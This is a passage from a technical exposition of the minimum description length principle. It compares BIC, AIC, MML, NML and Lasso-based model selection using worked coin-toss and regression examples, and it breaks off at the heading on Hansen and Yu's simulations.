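Gideon Schwarz, a statistician, published the same formula in 1978 for a different reason. He was a Bayesian, and wanted to know how probable each model makes the data when we average over its parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution. Suppose all biases of the coin are equally probable beforehand. Only those within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of $\hat\theta$ give the data a probability close to the maximum, and they hold roughly a fraction $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the prior. The average is therefore about the maximum divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and its minus logarithm is the minus log-likelihood plus ½ log n. With k parameters, and in the natural logarithms that statisticians use, this is the Bayesian information criterion:

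$$\text{BIC} = -\ln P(D\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\ln n.$$

The criterion selects the model with the smallest value. Many textbooks print twice this quantity, which leads to the same choice. The penalty comes from averaging within each model, and Schwarz's argument produces it whatever prior probabilities the models have. Lanterman therefore calls it misleading to interpret the penalty as a prior against models with many parameters.

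Akaike's criterion, AIC, dates from 1973 and has a penalty of k instead:

$$\text{AIC} = -\ln P(D\mid\hat\theta) + k.$$

Akaike wanted to know how well a fitted model would do on new data from the same source. If the model contains the true distribution, the fitted parameters match the old data better than the true ones do, by about half a nat per parameter on average, and match a new sample of the same size worse by about the same amount. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about one nat per parameter, and AIC adds a penalty to correct for this.

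AIC's penalty is 1.44 bits per parameter at any sample size, while the ½ log n penalty in BIC and Rissanen's formula is 3.3 bits at 100 observations and 10 bits at a million. With eight or more observations, BIC and Rissanen's formula require a larger improvement in fit than AIC does to add another parameter.

### One hundred tosses

Suppose a coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. One model assumes the coin is fair and has no free parameters. The other allows any bias and has one free parameter, the probability of heads.

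Under the fair coin each toss takes one bit, so the data take 100 bits. The best-fitting bias is 0.6. With that bias, each head takes −log 0.6 = 0.737 bits and each tail −log 0.4 = 1.322 bits, for a total of 44.2 + 52.9 = 97.1 bits. Stating the bias takes another ½ log 100 = 3.3 bits, which brings the total to 100.4. Naming the model takes one bit in either case, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and MDL selects the fair coin. With AIC's penalty the total for the free bias is 98.5 bits, so AIC selects the free bias. The table repeats the calculation for a few other counts.

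| Heads | Fair coin | Best bias, data only | Free bias, ½ log n penalty | Free bias, AIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 100 | 98.1 | 101.5 | 99.6 |
| 60 | 100 | 97.1 | 100.4 | 98.5 |
| 61 | 100 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| 62 | 100 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 97.2 |

With 62 heads both criteria choose the free bias. They disagree at 58, 59 and 60 heads, and at 40, 41 and 42.

The margin at 60 heads is only 0.4 bits, which is less than the terms the formula leaves out, so we should check it against a code that someone could use. If the writer chooses among the nine biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, naming one takes log 9 = 3.2 bits, and the total is 100.3 bits. Schwarz's average can also be calculated exactly here, and it is 100.1 bits if all biases are equally probable beforehand. All three calculations favor the fair coin, but the margins are too small to be strong evidence that the coin is fair.

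If the coin is fair, AIC wrongly selects the free bias in about 13 per cent of samples of 100 tosses, and the ½ log n penalty does so in about 3.5 per cent. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, AIC correctly selects the free bias because of an excess of heads in about 70 per cent of samples, and the ½ log n penalty does so in about 46 per cent. A heavier penalty gives fewer false alarms and more misses, and we cannot tell from the bit count alone which error is worse.

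More data will help in the second case. With 120 heads in 200 tosses, the best bias shortens the code for the data by 5.8 bits and takes 3.8 bits to encode, so MDL switches to it. The saving grows in proportion to n, while the number of bits needed to encode the bias grows only with the logarithm of n. When the coin is fair, more data does not help AIC in this way, because it still chooses a biased coin around 16 per cent of the time, however long the sample. Rissanen called AIC inconsistent for this reason in an abstract for a lecture at the University of Helsinki.

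### Wallace and Boulton's message

Chris Wallace and David Boulton minimised the length of a two-part message ten years before Rissanen. Their 1968 paper, *An information measure for classification*, is about sorting objects into an unknown number of classes. The message gives the number of classes and the typical measurements in each, then each object's class and how far its measurements deviate from the typical ones. Adding a class always improves the fit, but it shortens the message only if it saves more bits on the deviations than are needed to describe the class.

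Wallace later named the method minimum message length (MML). Grünwald reports that Wallace developed it without having heard of Kolmogorov complexity, which is further evidence that the two-part code can be reached without the theory of programs. Patrick and Wallace did measure hypotheses by program length in a 1982 study of the geometry of ancient stone circles. Rissanen knew of the 1968 paper before he published his own, and he cited it, but he worked mostly independently.

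MDL and MML differ in how they set L(H), and the choice can change the result. A code that uses only one bit for the bias 0.6 would describe the 60 heads in 98.1 bits and reverse the conclusion. Wallace took L(H) from a prior distribution that expresses what the researcher knows, and in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators* (1996) he explicitly calls MML Bayesian. Rissanen wanted to avoid such priors. Lanterman quotes Wallace and his colleague Freeman replying that prior information always exists and that "there can be no easy substitute for thinking what it is".

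If all biases are equally probable beforehand, the MML formula gives the free bias about 100.4 bits for 60 heads, the same as Rissanen's. Suppose instead that the coin comes from a workshop whose coins have biases spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. The prior density around 0.6 is then five times as high, which saves log 5 = 2.3 bits. The total falls to about 98 bits, and the free bias is now preferred for the same tosses. A researcher who knows the workshop would be wrong to ignore this, but if the range is a guess, the choice of model depends on that guess.

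Rissanen (1983) gave his alternative in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*. A rounded parameter divided by its precision is a whole number, so a code for all whole numbers works for any parameter. The reader of such a code must be able to find where the number ends, so the writer states the number's length, then the length of that length, and so on. The code length for a number m is log m + log log m + ..., including only the positive terms, plus a constant of about 1.5 bits. For 1,000 the terms are 9.97, 3.32, 1.73 and 0.79, which with the constant add up to about 17.3 bits. These lengths define a prior through the Kraft inequality, but Rissanen did not mean it to represent anyone's beliefs about the parameter.

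Lanterman describes the deeper difference between Wallace and Rissanen as one between average and worst cases. Wallace minimised the expected message length under an assumed distribution. Rissanen wanted a code whose length stays close to that of the best-fitting hypothesis for any data, though he made this aim explicit only after his 1978 and 1983 papers. It eventually led him to a single code for a whole model, which does not state the parameters.

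Rissanen and Wallace also had different uses for the parameters. Rissanen stated them as a means of choosing a model, and he usually took the maximum-likelihood values. Wallace cared about the estimates themselves, and his can differ from the maximum-likelihood values. If an event that occurs at a constant average rate happens 3 times in 10 hours, maximum likelihood gives a rate of 0.30 per hour, while one version of MML gives 0.35. The difference shrinks as data accumulate.

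### Simple models of a complex world

The two-part code prefers the simpler of two models that fit equally well. One objection is that this assumes the world is simple. The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?"

Rissanen would have rejected the premise, because he did not think a statistician should assume that any model is the true source of the data. In his foreword to Grünwald's book, he says the aim is to find a good explanation of the data, and that many people find this view unpalatable. Grünwald replies that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true, so it can be clever or stupid but not false.

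His example is a quantity that follows the exponential function with some noise, measured at points between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals the exponential function, so every candidate is false. With few observations, MDL selects a polynomial of low degree. As the sample grows, the degree rises, and with high probability the curve gets arbitrarily close to the exponential function. MDL can therefore end up selecting a complicated model even though it prefers simplicity at each sample size.

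Grünwald also explains why the simple model is the better choice when there is little data. There are few second-degree polynomials compared with the possible data patterns, so if one fits well, the fit is probably not an accident, and its error on future data will be about the same as on the data it was fitted to. High-degree polynomials can fit almost any small sample, so a good fit gives no such assurance, even if the true curve is among the candidates.

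We can check the argument on a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.52. A forecaster who assumes the coin is fair is using a false model and loses about 0.0012 bits per toss compared with one who knows the true probability. A forecaster who estimates the probability from 100 tosses is using a model that contains the truth, but loses about 0.0072 bits per toss on average, because the estimate is off by several hundredths. The false model forecasts better until there are about 625 tosses to estimate from.

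So Grünwald's reply holds for small samples, but it does not show that the ½ log n penalty makes MDL abandon the simple model at the right sample size. For this coin, the expected reduction in code length from estimating the bias does not exceed the penalty until about 4,600 tosses. Before then, at sample sizes where the estimated bias would already give slightly better forecasts, MDL will usually keep the fair coin.

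## 1984 to 1996: one code for a whole model, and forecasting as coding

In a two-part code, the number of bits that state the hypothesis depends on how the statistician chooses to encode hypotheses. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, a one-bit codeword for the bias 0.6 reversed the choice of model. In an extreme example from Grünwald, a statistician devises a new code for every sample size. For n observations, she lists only the Markov chains of order n − 1 whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and gives them codewords of equal length. The shortest description then always uses a chain that reproduces the data, so she overfits at every sample size.

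If a statistician must use the same code for all sample sizes, then for many kinds of model she will eventually find the true hypothesis, whichever code she picked. But two statisticians with different codes can still disagree on any sample of practical size, and the two-part rule gives no way to decide which of them is right.

From 1984, Rissanen developed codes that describe the data in one part, without first stating a hypothesis. Each code stands for a whole model. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) makes this the central idea of MDL. For each competing model, MDL finds a single distribution that can imitate every hypothesis in the model, then prefers the model whose distribution gives the shortest code for the data.

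### The best hypothesis in hindsight

Suppose a sender and a receiver must agree on a code before the data exist, and the sender wants to encode every sequence with the hypothesis that fits it best. For two coin tosses, the best bias is 1 for two heads and 0 for two tails, and each gives its sequence probability 1. For one head and one tail, the best bias is 1/2, which gives either order probability 1/4. The four probabilities add up to 5/2, which is more than 1, so by the Kraft inequality no code can have the corresponding lengths of 0, 0, 2 and 2 bits.

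Every real code is therefore longer than the best hypothesis on some sequences. The excess is the regret. For a code with distribution Q, a sequence x and the best-fitting parameter $\hat\theta(x)$, it is

$$\text{regret}(Q,x) = -\log Q(x) - \left[-\log P(x\mid\hat\theta(x))\right].$$

A code is universal for a model if its regret per observation shrinks to zero as the number of observations grows, whatever the data are. Grünwald notes that the word "universal" is misleading, because such a code is universal only relative to its model.

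The two-part code is already universal, but it wastes codewords. With the nine biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the sender can describe any sequence in nine ways but only uses the shortest. If we add up the probabilities of all nine descriptions instead, every sequence becomes more probable and its code shorter. For the 60 heads, the two-part code takes 100.3 bits, the fair coin takes 100, and the mixture of the same nine biases takes 99.96.

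### Every forecasting strategy is a code

There is also a way to build a one-part code without listing any hypotheses. Rissanen described it in 1984, as did the statistician Philip Dawid in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). It starts from the chain rule of probability. Write $x^i$ for the first i observations. For any distribution P over sequences,

$$P(x^n) = \frac{P(x^1)}{1}\cdot\frac{P(x^2)}{P(x^1)}\cdots\frac{P(x^n)}{P(x^{n-1})} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i\mid x^{i-1}),$$

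because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Taking minus logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(x^n) = \left[-\log P(x_1)\right] + \left[-\log P(x_2\mid x^1)\right] + \dots + \left[-\log P(x_n\mid x^{n-1})\right].$$

The left side is the code length of the whole sequence. Each term on the right is the log loss of a forecast of one observation from the earlier ones. The two sides are equal for every individual sequence, without assuming that P or any other distribution produced the data.

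The converse matters more for forecasting. Any rule that turns the past into probabilities for the next observation defines a code, whether or not the rule came from a statistical model. Let $P(x^n)$ be the product of the probabilities the rule gives to the successive observations in $x^n$. For a fixed past, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to 1, so summing $P(x^n)$ over the last observation gives $P(x^{n-1})$. Repeating this down to the first observation shows that $P(x^n)$ sums to 1 over all sequences of length $n$. It is therefore a probability distribution, and every distribution has a code. Arithmetic coding produces the code directly from the forecasts. The receiver decodes one symbol, then applies the same rule to the symbols decoded so far to get the forecast needed for the next one, so no parameters need to be sent.

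Suppose a forecaster gives heads the probability (heads so far + 1/2)/(tosses so far + 1), and the tosses come out heads, heads, tails. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6, so her losses are 1, 0.415 and 2.585 bits, or 4 bits in total. The product of the probabilities is 1/16. The individual forecasts differ if the order is heads, tails, heads or tails, heads, heads, but the product is still 1/16. Three heads in a row have probability 5/16, as do three tails. The probabilities of the eight possible sequences add up to 2 · 5/16 + 6 · 1/16 = 1.

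This is the main argument for MDL as a forecasting principle. According to Grünwald and Roos, MDL assigns each model a forecasting strategy with a small regret, then picks the model whose strategy has the smallest total loss on the data. Overfitting gives no advantage because each forecast uses only earlier observations. For example, the fourth-degree polynomial that passes through five points can't be used to forecast the fifth, since fitting it requires that point.

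### How far the argument reaches

Dawid called this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". It resembles cross-validation, in which a statistician leaves out each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and checks the forecast of the one left out. The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* points out that cross-validation still leaks information, because observation 3 helps to forecast observation 8 and vice versa. Forecasting each observation only from earlier ones prevents this.

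Code length equals log loss, and other scores can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.51 a hundred times, and so never makes a wrong call. Another gives 0.99 each time to the outcome she expects and is wrong five times. The second has the lower total log loss, 35 bits against 97, but the first has fewer wrong calls. Barron, Rissanen and Yu reply that almost all the usual measures of error can be expressed as code lengths. Squared error is the standard case, because the log loss of a bell curve with a fixed width is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Dawid also proposed comparing forecasts step by step under other losses, but the total is then not the length of a code for the data unless someone converts the loss into a code length.

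The identity also concerns the total loss over the whole sample, including the first forecasts, when the forecaster knew almost nothing. A forecaster who has estimated a coin's bias from m tosses loses on average about 0.72/m bits more on the next toss than one who knows the bias. Summed over all m up to n, this comes to roughly 0.72 ln n bits, which is ½ log n. To leading order, Rissanen's 1978 code uses the same number of bits to state a parameter, so its penalty for a parameter is also the loss from learning that parameter while forecasting.

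Rissanen (1986), in *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, proved that this extra code length is practically unavoidable. With k parameters, it is at least about (k/2) log n on average, for all but a negligible fraction of the sources in the model. The bound also limits how accurate forecasts can be. The exceptions occur because a fixed forecast can happen to match the source. Always giving heads a probability of 0.6 adds no code length if that is the coin's true bias, but for any other bias the extra length grows on average in proportion to the number of tosses.

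Learning a parameter adds to the total loss mostly in the early forecasts, so the strategy with the smaller total does not always make the better next forecast. This is why MDL keeps the fair-coin model for so long when the true bias is 0.52, even after estimating the bias starts to give slightly better forecasts. The criterion is well suited to someone who has to forecast from the first observation, but less so to someone who already has 2,000 tosses and only cares about the next one.

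Finally, the total code length depends on the forecasting strategy, and a model allows many strategies. Two forecasters who both assume a coin of unknown bias can make different forecasts and so get different code lengths. We therefore have to choose which strategy represents the model. Rissanen and others developed three main ways to choose.

### Averaging over the biases

The Bayesian mixture averages the probabilities of the data over all parameter values, weighted by a prior density w. If x contains h heads and t tails,

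$$P(x) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}\, w(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

For the coin, Rissanen's theory favours the prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed for cases with no useful prior knowledge:

$$w(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}.$$

It gives more weight to biases near 0 and 1, where a small change in the bias makes a large difference to the data.

The forecast that follows from this prior is a simple fraction. Let A(h, t) be the integral of $\theta^{h-1/2}(1-\theta)^{t-1/2}$ from 0 to 1, so that the probability of the data is A(h, t)/π. The function $\theta^{h+1/2}(1-\theta)^{t+1/2}$ is zero at both ends of the interval, so its derivative integrates to zero. Writing out the derivative gives

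$$\left(h+\tfrac12\right)A(h,t+1) = \left(t+\tfrac12\right)A(h+1,t).$$

The next toss is either heads or tails, so A(h + 1, t) + A(h, t + 1) = A(h, t). Solving the two equations gives the forecast of heads after m = h + t tosses:

$$\frac{A(h+1,t)}{A(h,t)} = \frac{h+\frac12}{m+1}.$$

The forecaster above used this rule for heads, heads, tails. It estimates the bias as if half a head and half a tail had come before the first toss. With a uniform prior, the same steps give (h + 1)/(m + 2), the rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which in effect adds a whole head and a whole tail.

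### Plugging in the latest estimate

The prequential plug-in code is simpler because it needs no prior and no integral. Before each observation, the forecaster fits the model to the past data and forecasts with the fitted hypothesis.

She can't always use the best fit, though. After two tails the best-fitting bias is 0, so if the third toss is heads her loss is infinite, and the model would lose every comparison however well it predicted later tosses. She can avoid this by smoothing the estimate. The natural smoothing for a coin is again (h + 1/2)/(m + 1), which makes the plug-in code the same as the mixture code.

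Grünwald and Roos stress that this exact agreement between the plug-in and mixture forecasts is special to models of coins, dice and the like. Suppose the model consists of bell curves with known variance σ² and unknown mean. After m measurements, the plug-in forecast is the curve in the model centred on the average so far. With a flat prior on the mean, the mixture forecast has the same centre but a larger variance, σ²(1 + 1/m), because it includes the uncertainty about the mean, so it is not one of the curves in the model.

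This difference becomes a problem when the data do not come from the model. For a plug-in forecaster with one parameter, the expected regret is ½ log n times the ratio of the data's actual variance to the variance under the closest hypothesis in the model. A Poisson model for counts, for example, assumes that the variance equals the mean. If the real variance is three times the mean, the expected regret after 100 observations is about 10 bits instead of 3.3. Grünwald and Kotłowski proved in 2010 that no smoothing removes this excess as long as every forecast is a hypothesis from the model. Widening the forecast slightly, as the mixture does, removes it. For the mixture and for NML, the (k/2) log n regret holds for individual sequences, with no assumption about their source.

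### The smallest worst-case regret

The choice of a prior or a smoothing rule still seems to leave something to taste. Yuri Shtarkov removed it in 1987 by asking which code has the smallest regret in the worst case. Write m(x) for the probability that the best hypothesis in hindsight gives to x, and add it up over all sequences of length n:

$$C = \sum_{x} m(x), \qquad \text{NML}(x) = \frac{m(x)}{C}.$$

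The numbers m(x) sum to C, which is greater than 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing each by C gives probabilities that sum to 1, and these define the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code. Its regret on x is log m(x) − log NML(x) = log C, which is the same for every sequence.

No code has a smaller worst-case regret than NML. The probabilities under any other distribution Q also add up to at most 1, so Q must give at least one sequence a smaller probability than NML does. On that sequence, the regret of Q is larger than log C.

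For three tosses, the two constant sequences have m(x) = 1 and the other six have (2/3)²(1/3) = 4/27 each, so C = 78/27 and the regret is log₂ C = 1.53 bits for every sequence. The mixture with Jeffreys' prior has a lower regret, 1.25 bits, on the six mixed sequences, but a higher worst-case regret, 1.68 bits, on the two constant ones.

For 100 tosses the codes compare as follows.

| Regret in bits after 100 tosses | 55 heads | 60 heads | 100 heads |
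|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code, nine biases | 3.89 | 3.17 | 18.37 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 3.01 | 3.04 | 6.66 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior (same as smoothed plug-in) | 3.65 | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| NML | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

The uniform prior does best when the numbers of heads and tails are similar, and worse when nearly all the tosses land the same way. The result for 60 heads changes little. The data take 97.1 bits under the best-fitting bias and 100.8 bits under NML, so the fair coin is still ahead by 0.8 bits. But that difference no longer depends on how someone chose to encode the bias.

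Rissanen connected Shtarkov's code with MDL in 1996. The constant log C is the parametric complexity of the model, and the full length −log NML(x) is the stochastic complexity of the data, a term he had introduced in 1986 for the fewest binary digits that can encode the data with the help of the model. Choosing a model by NML means minimising

$$-\log P(x\mid\hat\theta(x)) + \log C,$$

which is again a sum of misfit and complexity, although no part of the code states a hypothesis.

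### What parametric complexity counts

C can be read as the number of hypotheses that n observations can tell apart. For example, a model might contain just two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.4 and 0.6. In a single toss, the second coin fits heads best and the first fits tails best, and each gives that outcome probability 0.6, so C = 1.2 and the complexity is 0.26 bits. One toss hardly distinguishes the coins, so the model is barely more complex than a single coin. With 100 tosses, the wrong coin fits better only about 2 per cent of the time, so C rises to 1.96 and the complexity to 0.97 bits, close to the one bit needed to name one of two coins. Grünwald shows that for any finite model, C is the number of hypotheses minus the sum, over all of them, of the probability that data from one hypothesis fit another better.

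A coin's bias can take infinitely many values, but most of them are practically indistinguishable in 100 tosses. C, which roughly counts the distinguishable ones, is 13.2, and its base-2 logarithm is the 3.72 bits in the table. The best spacing for the two-part code of 1978 was about 0.1, which allows about ten biases, so the two counts roughly agree.

For large n we can calculate C without adding up all the sequences. Group them by the number of heads. The sequences with h heads together contribute the probability that a coin of bias θ = h/n lands heads exactly h times in n tosses, which for large n is about

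$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n\,\theta(1-\theta)}}.$$

Successive values of θ are 1/n apart, so the sum over h is about n times an integral over θ:

$$C \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\int_0^1 \frac{d\theta}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;\pi.$$

The expression 1/(θ(1 − θ)) is the Fisher information I(θ) of a coin. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood of one observation curves, on average, and thus how precisely each observation pins down the parameter. In 1996 Rissanen gave the general formula for a model with k parameters:

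$$\log C = \frac{k}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{|I(\theta)|}\,d\theta + o(1).$$

With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix and |I(θ)| is its determinant. The term o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as n grows. For the coin, the integral is π, so the complexity is about ½ log n + 0.33. At 100 tosses this gives 3.65 bits, while the exact value is 3.72 bits.

The formula also gives a reason to choose Jeffreys' prior. The regret of a mixture with prior w is about (k/2) log(n/2π) plus the logarithm of √|I(θ)|/w(θ) at the best-fitting θ. Jeffreys' prior, in its general form, is proportional to √|I(θ)|, so this ratio is the same everywhere and equals the integral in Rissanen's formula. For large n, the mixture is then almost the same as NML unless the best fit is near the edge of the parameter range. At the edge, with 100 heads out of 100, the mixture still needs about 0.4 bits more than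 NML.

The first term of the formula contains the same (k/2) log n as the 1978 code and Schwarz's criterion. The integral is what they lack, and it depends on which distributions the parameters can produce. Recall the workshop whose coins all have biases between 0.5 and 0.7. A model of these coins has one parameter, like the model with any bias, and ½ log n gives both the same penalty. But adding up the best fits over all sequences of 100 tosses gives this narrower model a complexity of 1.4 bits instead of 3.7. It describes the 60 heads in 98.5 bits and beats the fair coin. (As before, the range has to come from knowledge of the workshop and not from the tosses.)

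The expansion can be inaccurate, as it is for the narrow model. There the formula gives 0.7 bits, half the correct value, because many sequences have a proportion of heads outside the model's range, so their best-fitting parameter lies at its edge. The error disappears slowly as the sample grows. Grünwald warns that the expansion does not hold for all models, and that the number of parameters must be much smaller than n. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, remarks that people still regularly call the (k/2) log n formula "the MDL principle", and argues that work should move on to codes like NML.

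### Models with infinite complexity

The sum C is always finite if each observation has finitely many possible values. For measurements on a continuous scale the sum becomes an integral, and the integral is often infinite. Take n measurements from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and unknown mean. If the average must lie in an interval of width B, then

$$C = \frac{B\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

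For n = 100 and B = 10 this gives a complexity of 5.3 bits. Each doubling of the width adds one bit, so with no limit on the mean the complexity is infinite and NML does not exist. NML also does not exist for many other common models, for the same reason.

One could limit the parameters to a bounded range, but Grünwald and Roos object that it is unclear where to put the limits. An early repair, which Rissanen suggested in 1996, was to state a bound for the mean first and then to use NML within that bound. This brings back a small two-part code. The more recent repair is a luckiness function v(θ), a non-negative weight on the parameters that the statistician chooses before seeing the data. It enters the definition of NML like this:

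$$\text{NML}_v(x) = \frac{\max_\theta P(x\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)}{\int \max_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)\,dy}.$$

If v is 1 everywhere, this is Shtarkov's code. For the bell curve, a suitable choice is $v(\mu) = e^{-\mu^2/(2\tau^2)}$, which gives a finite complexity of ½ log(1 + nτ²). With n = 100 and τ = 10, this is 6.6 bits. The regret now depends on the data. Compared with the code for the best-fitting mean, this code is 6.6 bits longer if the average is 0, 7.4 bits longer if it is 10, and 24.7 bits longer if it is 50. A statistician whose data have an average near zero is lucky and gets a short code, while one whose data have an average of 50 needs more data before the model can be selected over another.

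A luckiness function looks like a prior, and one can convert many luckiness functions into priors. According to Grünwald and Roos, though, a luckiness function does not have to integrate to a finite number and, more importantly, does not express a belief. A Bayesian who gives some parameters a high prior probability considers them likely, while someone who gives them a high luckiness only hopes to do well with little data if they fit. The statistician still has to choose the function, and the choice affects the result in small samples. Grünwald and Roos grant that the choice is often partly subjective, but argue that there is usually a best default. If C is finite without a luckiness function, the default is to use none. If it is infinite, one can set aside the first few observations, the same ones for every model, and use their likelihood as v. For the bell curve a single observation is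 enough, and the complexity for the remaining 99 is then ½ log(100/2π), or 2 bits.

### Why NML needs to know when the data end

Another drawback of NML, which matters for forecasting in particular, is that the probability it gives the first tosses depends on how many tosses there will be in total. For two tosses C is 5/2, so two heads have a probability of 1/(5/2) = 0.4. For three tosses C is 78/27, and two heads followed by either result have a probability of 27/78 + 4/78 = 0.397. After one head, NML therefore gives another head a probability of 0.8 if the experiment ends with the second toss, and 0.795 if it ends with the third. The mixture with Jeffreys' prior gives 0.75 in both cases.

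Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014) proved in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* that the NML distribution for n coin tosses is always a weighted sum of the distributions of at most n + 1 coins, if negative weights are allowed. For two tosses, NML gives weight 0.3 to a coin that always lands heads, 0.3 to one that always lands tails, and 0.4 to a fair coin. For three tosses, we can use coins with biases 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, with weights of about 0.23, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.23. Because the coins and weights change with n, a forecaster who follows NML in effect holds a different prior for each length of the experiment. The weighted sum also makes forecasts faster to compute. Forecasting the third of 100 tosses directly requires a sum over about $2^{98}$ possible continuations, while the weighted sum needs at most 101 terms.

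The dependence on n disappears only for a few special models. Grünwald and Roos report a result by Watanabe and Roos that for coins and dice no strategy that ignores n can reach the worst-case regret of NML, even in the limit of long sequences. However, a strategy that uses a rough estimate of n can get close. They propose adding slightly less than half a head and half a tail to the counts, with the exact amount depending on n. For 100 tosses the forecast is (h + 0.42)/(m + 0.85), and its worst-case regret is about 3.8 bits, compared with 4.15 for Jeffreys' rule and 3.72 for NML.

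When a statistician compares models on a finished data set, n is known and the problem does not arise. It does arise in forecasting, because the NML code for 100 tosses gives no probability for toss 101. To get one, a forecaster has to treat the 100 tosses as the start of a longer experiment, and the probability depends on the length she assumes.

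## How MDL is used to choose among statistical models

To choose among models, a statistician can use any of the universal codes above. Grünwald and Roos state the procedure in general form. List the candidate models and fix a universal code for each. Then fix a code for the names of the models, in which the name of model M takes L(M) bits, and select the model with the smallest total

$$L(M) - \log \bar P_M(x),$$

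where x is the data and $\bar P_M$ is the universal distribution that stands for M. The list may be infinite, like the list of polynomials of every degree, in which case the names must get longer along the list to satisfy the Kraft inequality.

When there are only a few candidates, their names can all have the same length, so the first term does not affect the comparison. For the coin with 60 heads, the names "fair" and "any bias" took one bit each. When there are many candidates, differences in name length can change which model is selected.

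### Why names cost bits

Suppose a researcher has 100 yes-or-no outcomes and 1,000 columns of yes-or-no data that might help predict them. Unknown to her, every entry comes from a fair coin. Each column gives her a model with one free parameter, the probability that an outcome agrees with the column. The chance that a given column agrees with 66 or more of the outcomes is 0.09 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 59 per cent.

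With 66 agreements, that column's NML code describes the outcomes in 92.5 + 3.7 = 96.2 bits, compared with 100 bits for the fair coin. If she ignores the bits needed to name the column, she adopts a worthless predictor. Naming one column out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, which brings its total to 106.2, so the fair coin gives the shorter description.

The 10 bits used to name a model correct exactly for the size of the search. A model's name followed by the data encoded with that model is itself a code for the data, so the no-hypercompression inequality applies to the whole procedure. If the fair coin is the true source, the chance that any column saves at least k bits, once its name is counted, is at most $2^{-k}$, however many columns there are.

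### Variable selection in regression

Linear regression explains a quantity as a sum of predictors, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise. With m candidate predictors there are $2^m$ subsets, and each subset is a model. Grünwald and Roos name a subset in two steps. They give its size j, a number from 0 to m, and then its position in a list of all subsets of that size:

$$L(\text{subset}) = \log(m+1) + \log\binom{m}{j}.$$

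| Predictors in the subset | Bits if m = 20 | Bits if m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 52.9 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 87.8 |
| all | 4.4 | 10.0 |

The alternative is to give every subset a name of m bits. All names then have the same length, so there is no correction for the number of subsets searched.

Suppose a regression has 100 observations, noise of known size, and 20 predictors that are uncorrelated with one another. Let t be a predictor's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Including the predictor shortens the code for the data by t²/2 nats. AIC includes it if this saving exceeds 1 nat, or |t| > 1.41. A penalty of ½ ln n raises the threshold to 2.15, and adding the code length needed to identify the first predictor raises it to 3.26. If all 20 predictors are irrelevant, AIC selects at least one of them 97 per cent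 of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the ½ ln n penalty and about 2 per cent when the code length for identifying the predictor is added.

A stricter rule misses more real effects. If a predictor's true coefficient is 2.5 standard errors, the three rules detect it with probabilities of 86, 64 and 22 per cent.

Giving short names to small subsets, like choosing a luckiness function, does not imply any belief about which subset is right. According to Grünwald and Roos, the statistician may even be almost certain that a larger subset will do better once there are more data.

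### The Lasso as an MDL estimator

Comparing all subsets of 20 predictors means about a million fits, and with 50 predictors it means about $10^{15}$. Most practitioners therefore use the Lasso, which keeps all the predictors and picks the coefficients β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}\Big(y_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value rises at a constant rate from zero, so a coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the misfit faster than it raises the penalty. The Lasso thus selects variables without searching through subsets.

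The Lasso does not encode which predictors are included, but Grünwald and Roos show that it still fits the modern definition of MDL. It uses a single model containing all the predictors, with a luckiness function that decreases exponentially with the sum of the absolute coefficients. The Lasso estimate maximises the likelihood times this function, which is the numerator of the NML formula with luckiness. The denominator is the same for all coefficients β, so it does not affect the estimate. But it changes with the penalty weight λ, so choosing λ by code length requires calculating it.

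The two methods still give different answers. With uncorrelated predictors, the Lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same number of standard errors. If that number is 3.26, it drops the same irrelevant predictors as the rule with names, but it also reduces a coefficient of 10 standard errors to 6.74, while the subset method leaves it at 10.

Andrew Barron and others showed in 2008 that the Lasso minimises a code length under conditions such as normally distributed noise. Grünwald and Mehta extended this in 2019 to penalised estimators in general, provided the complexity is finite. Finite complexity does not guarantee that the estimates converge to the truth. Grünwald and Mehta's proof of convergence requires a somewhat different complexity measure to grow more slowly than n.

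### Hansen and Yu's simulations

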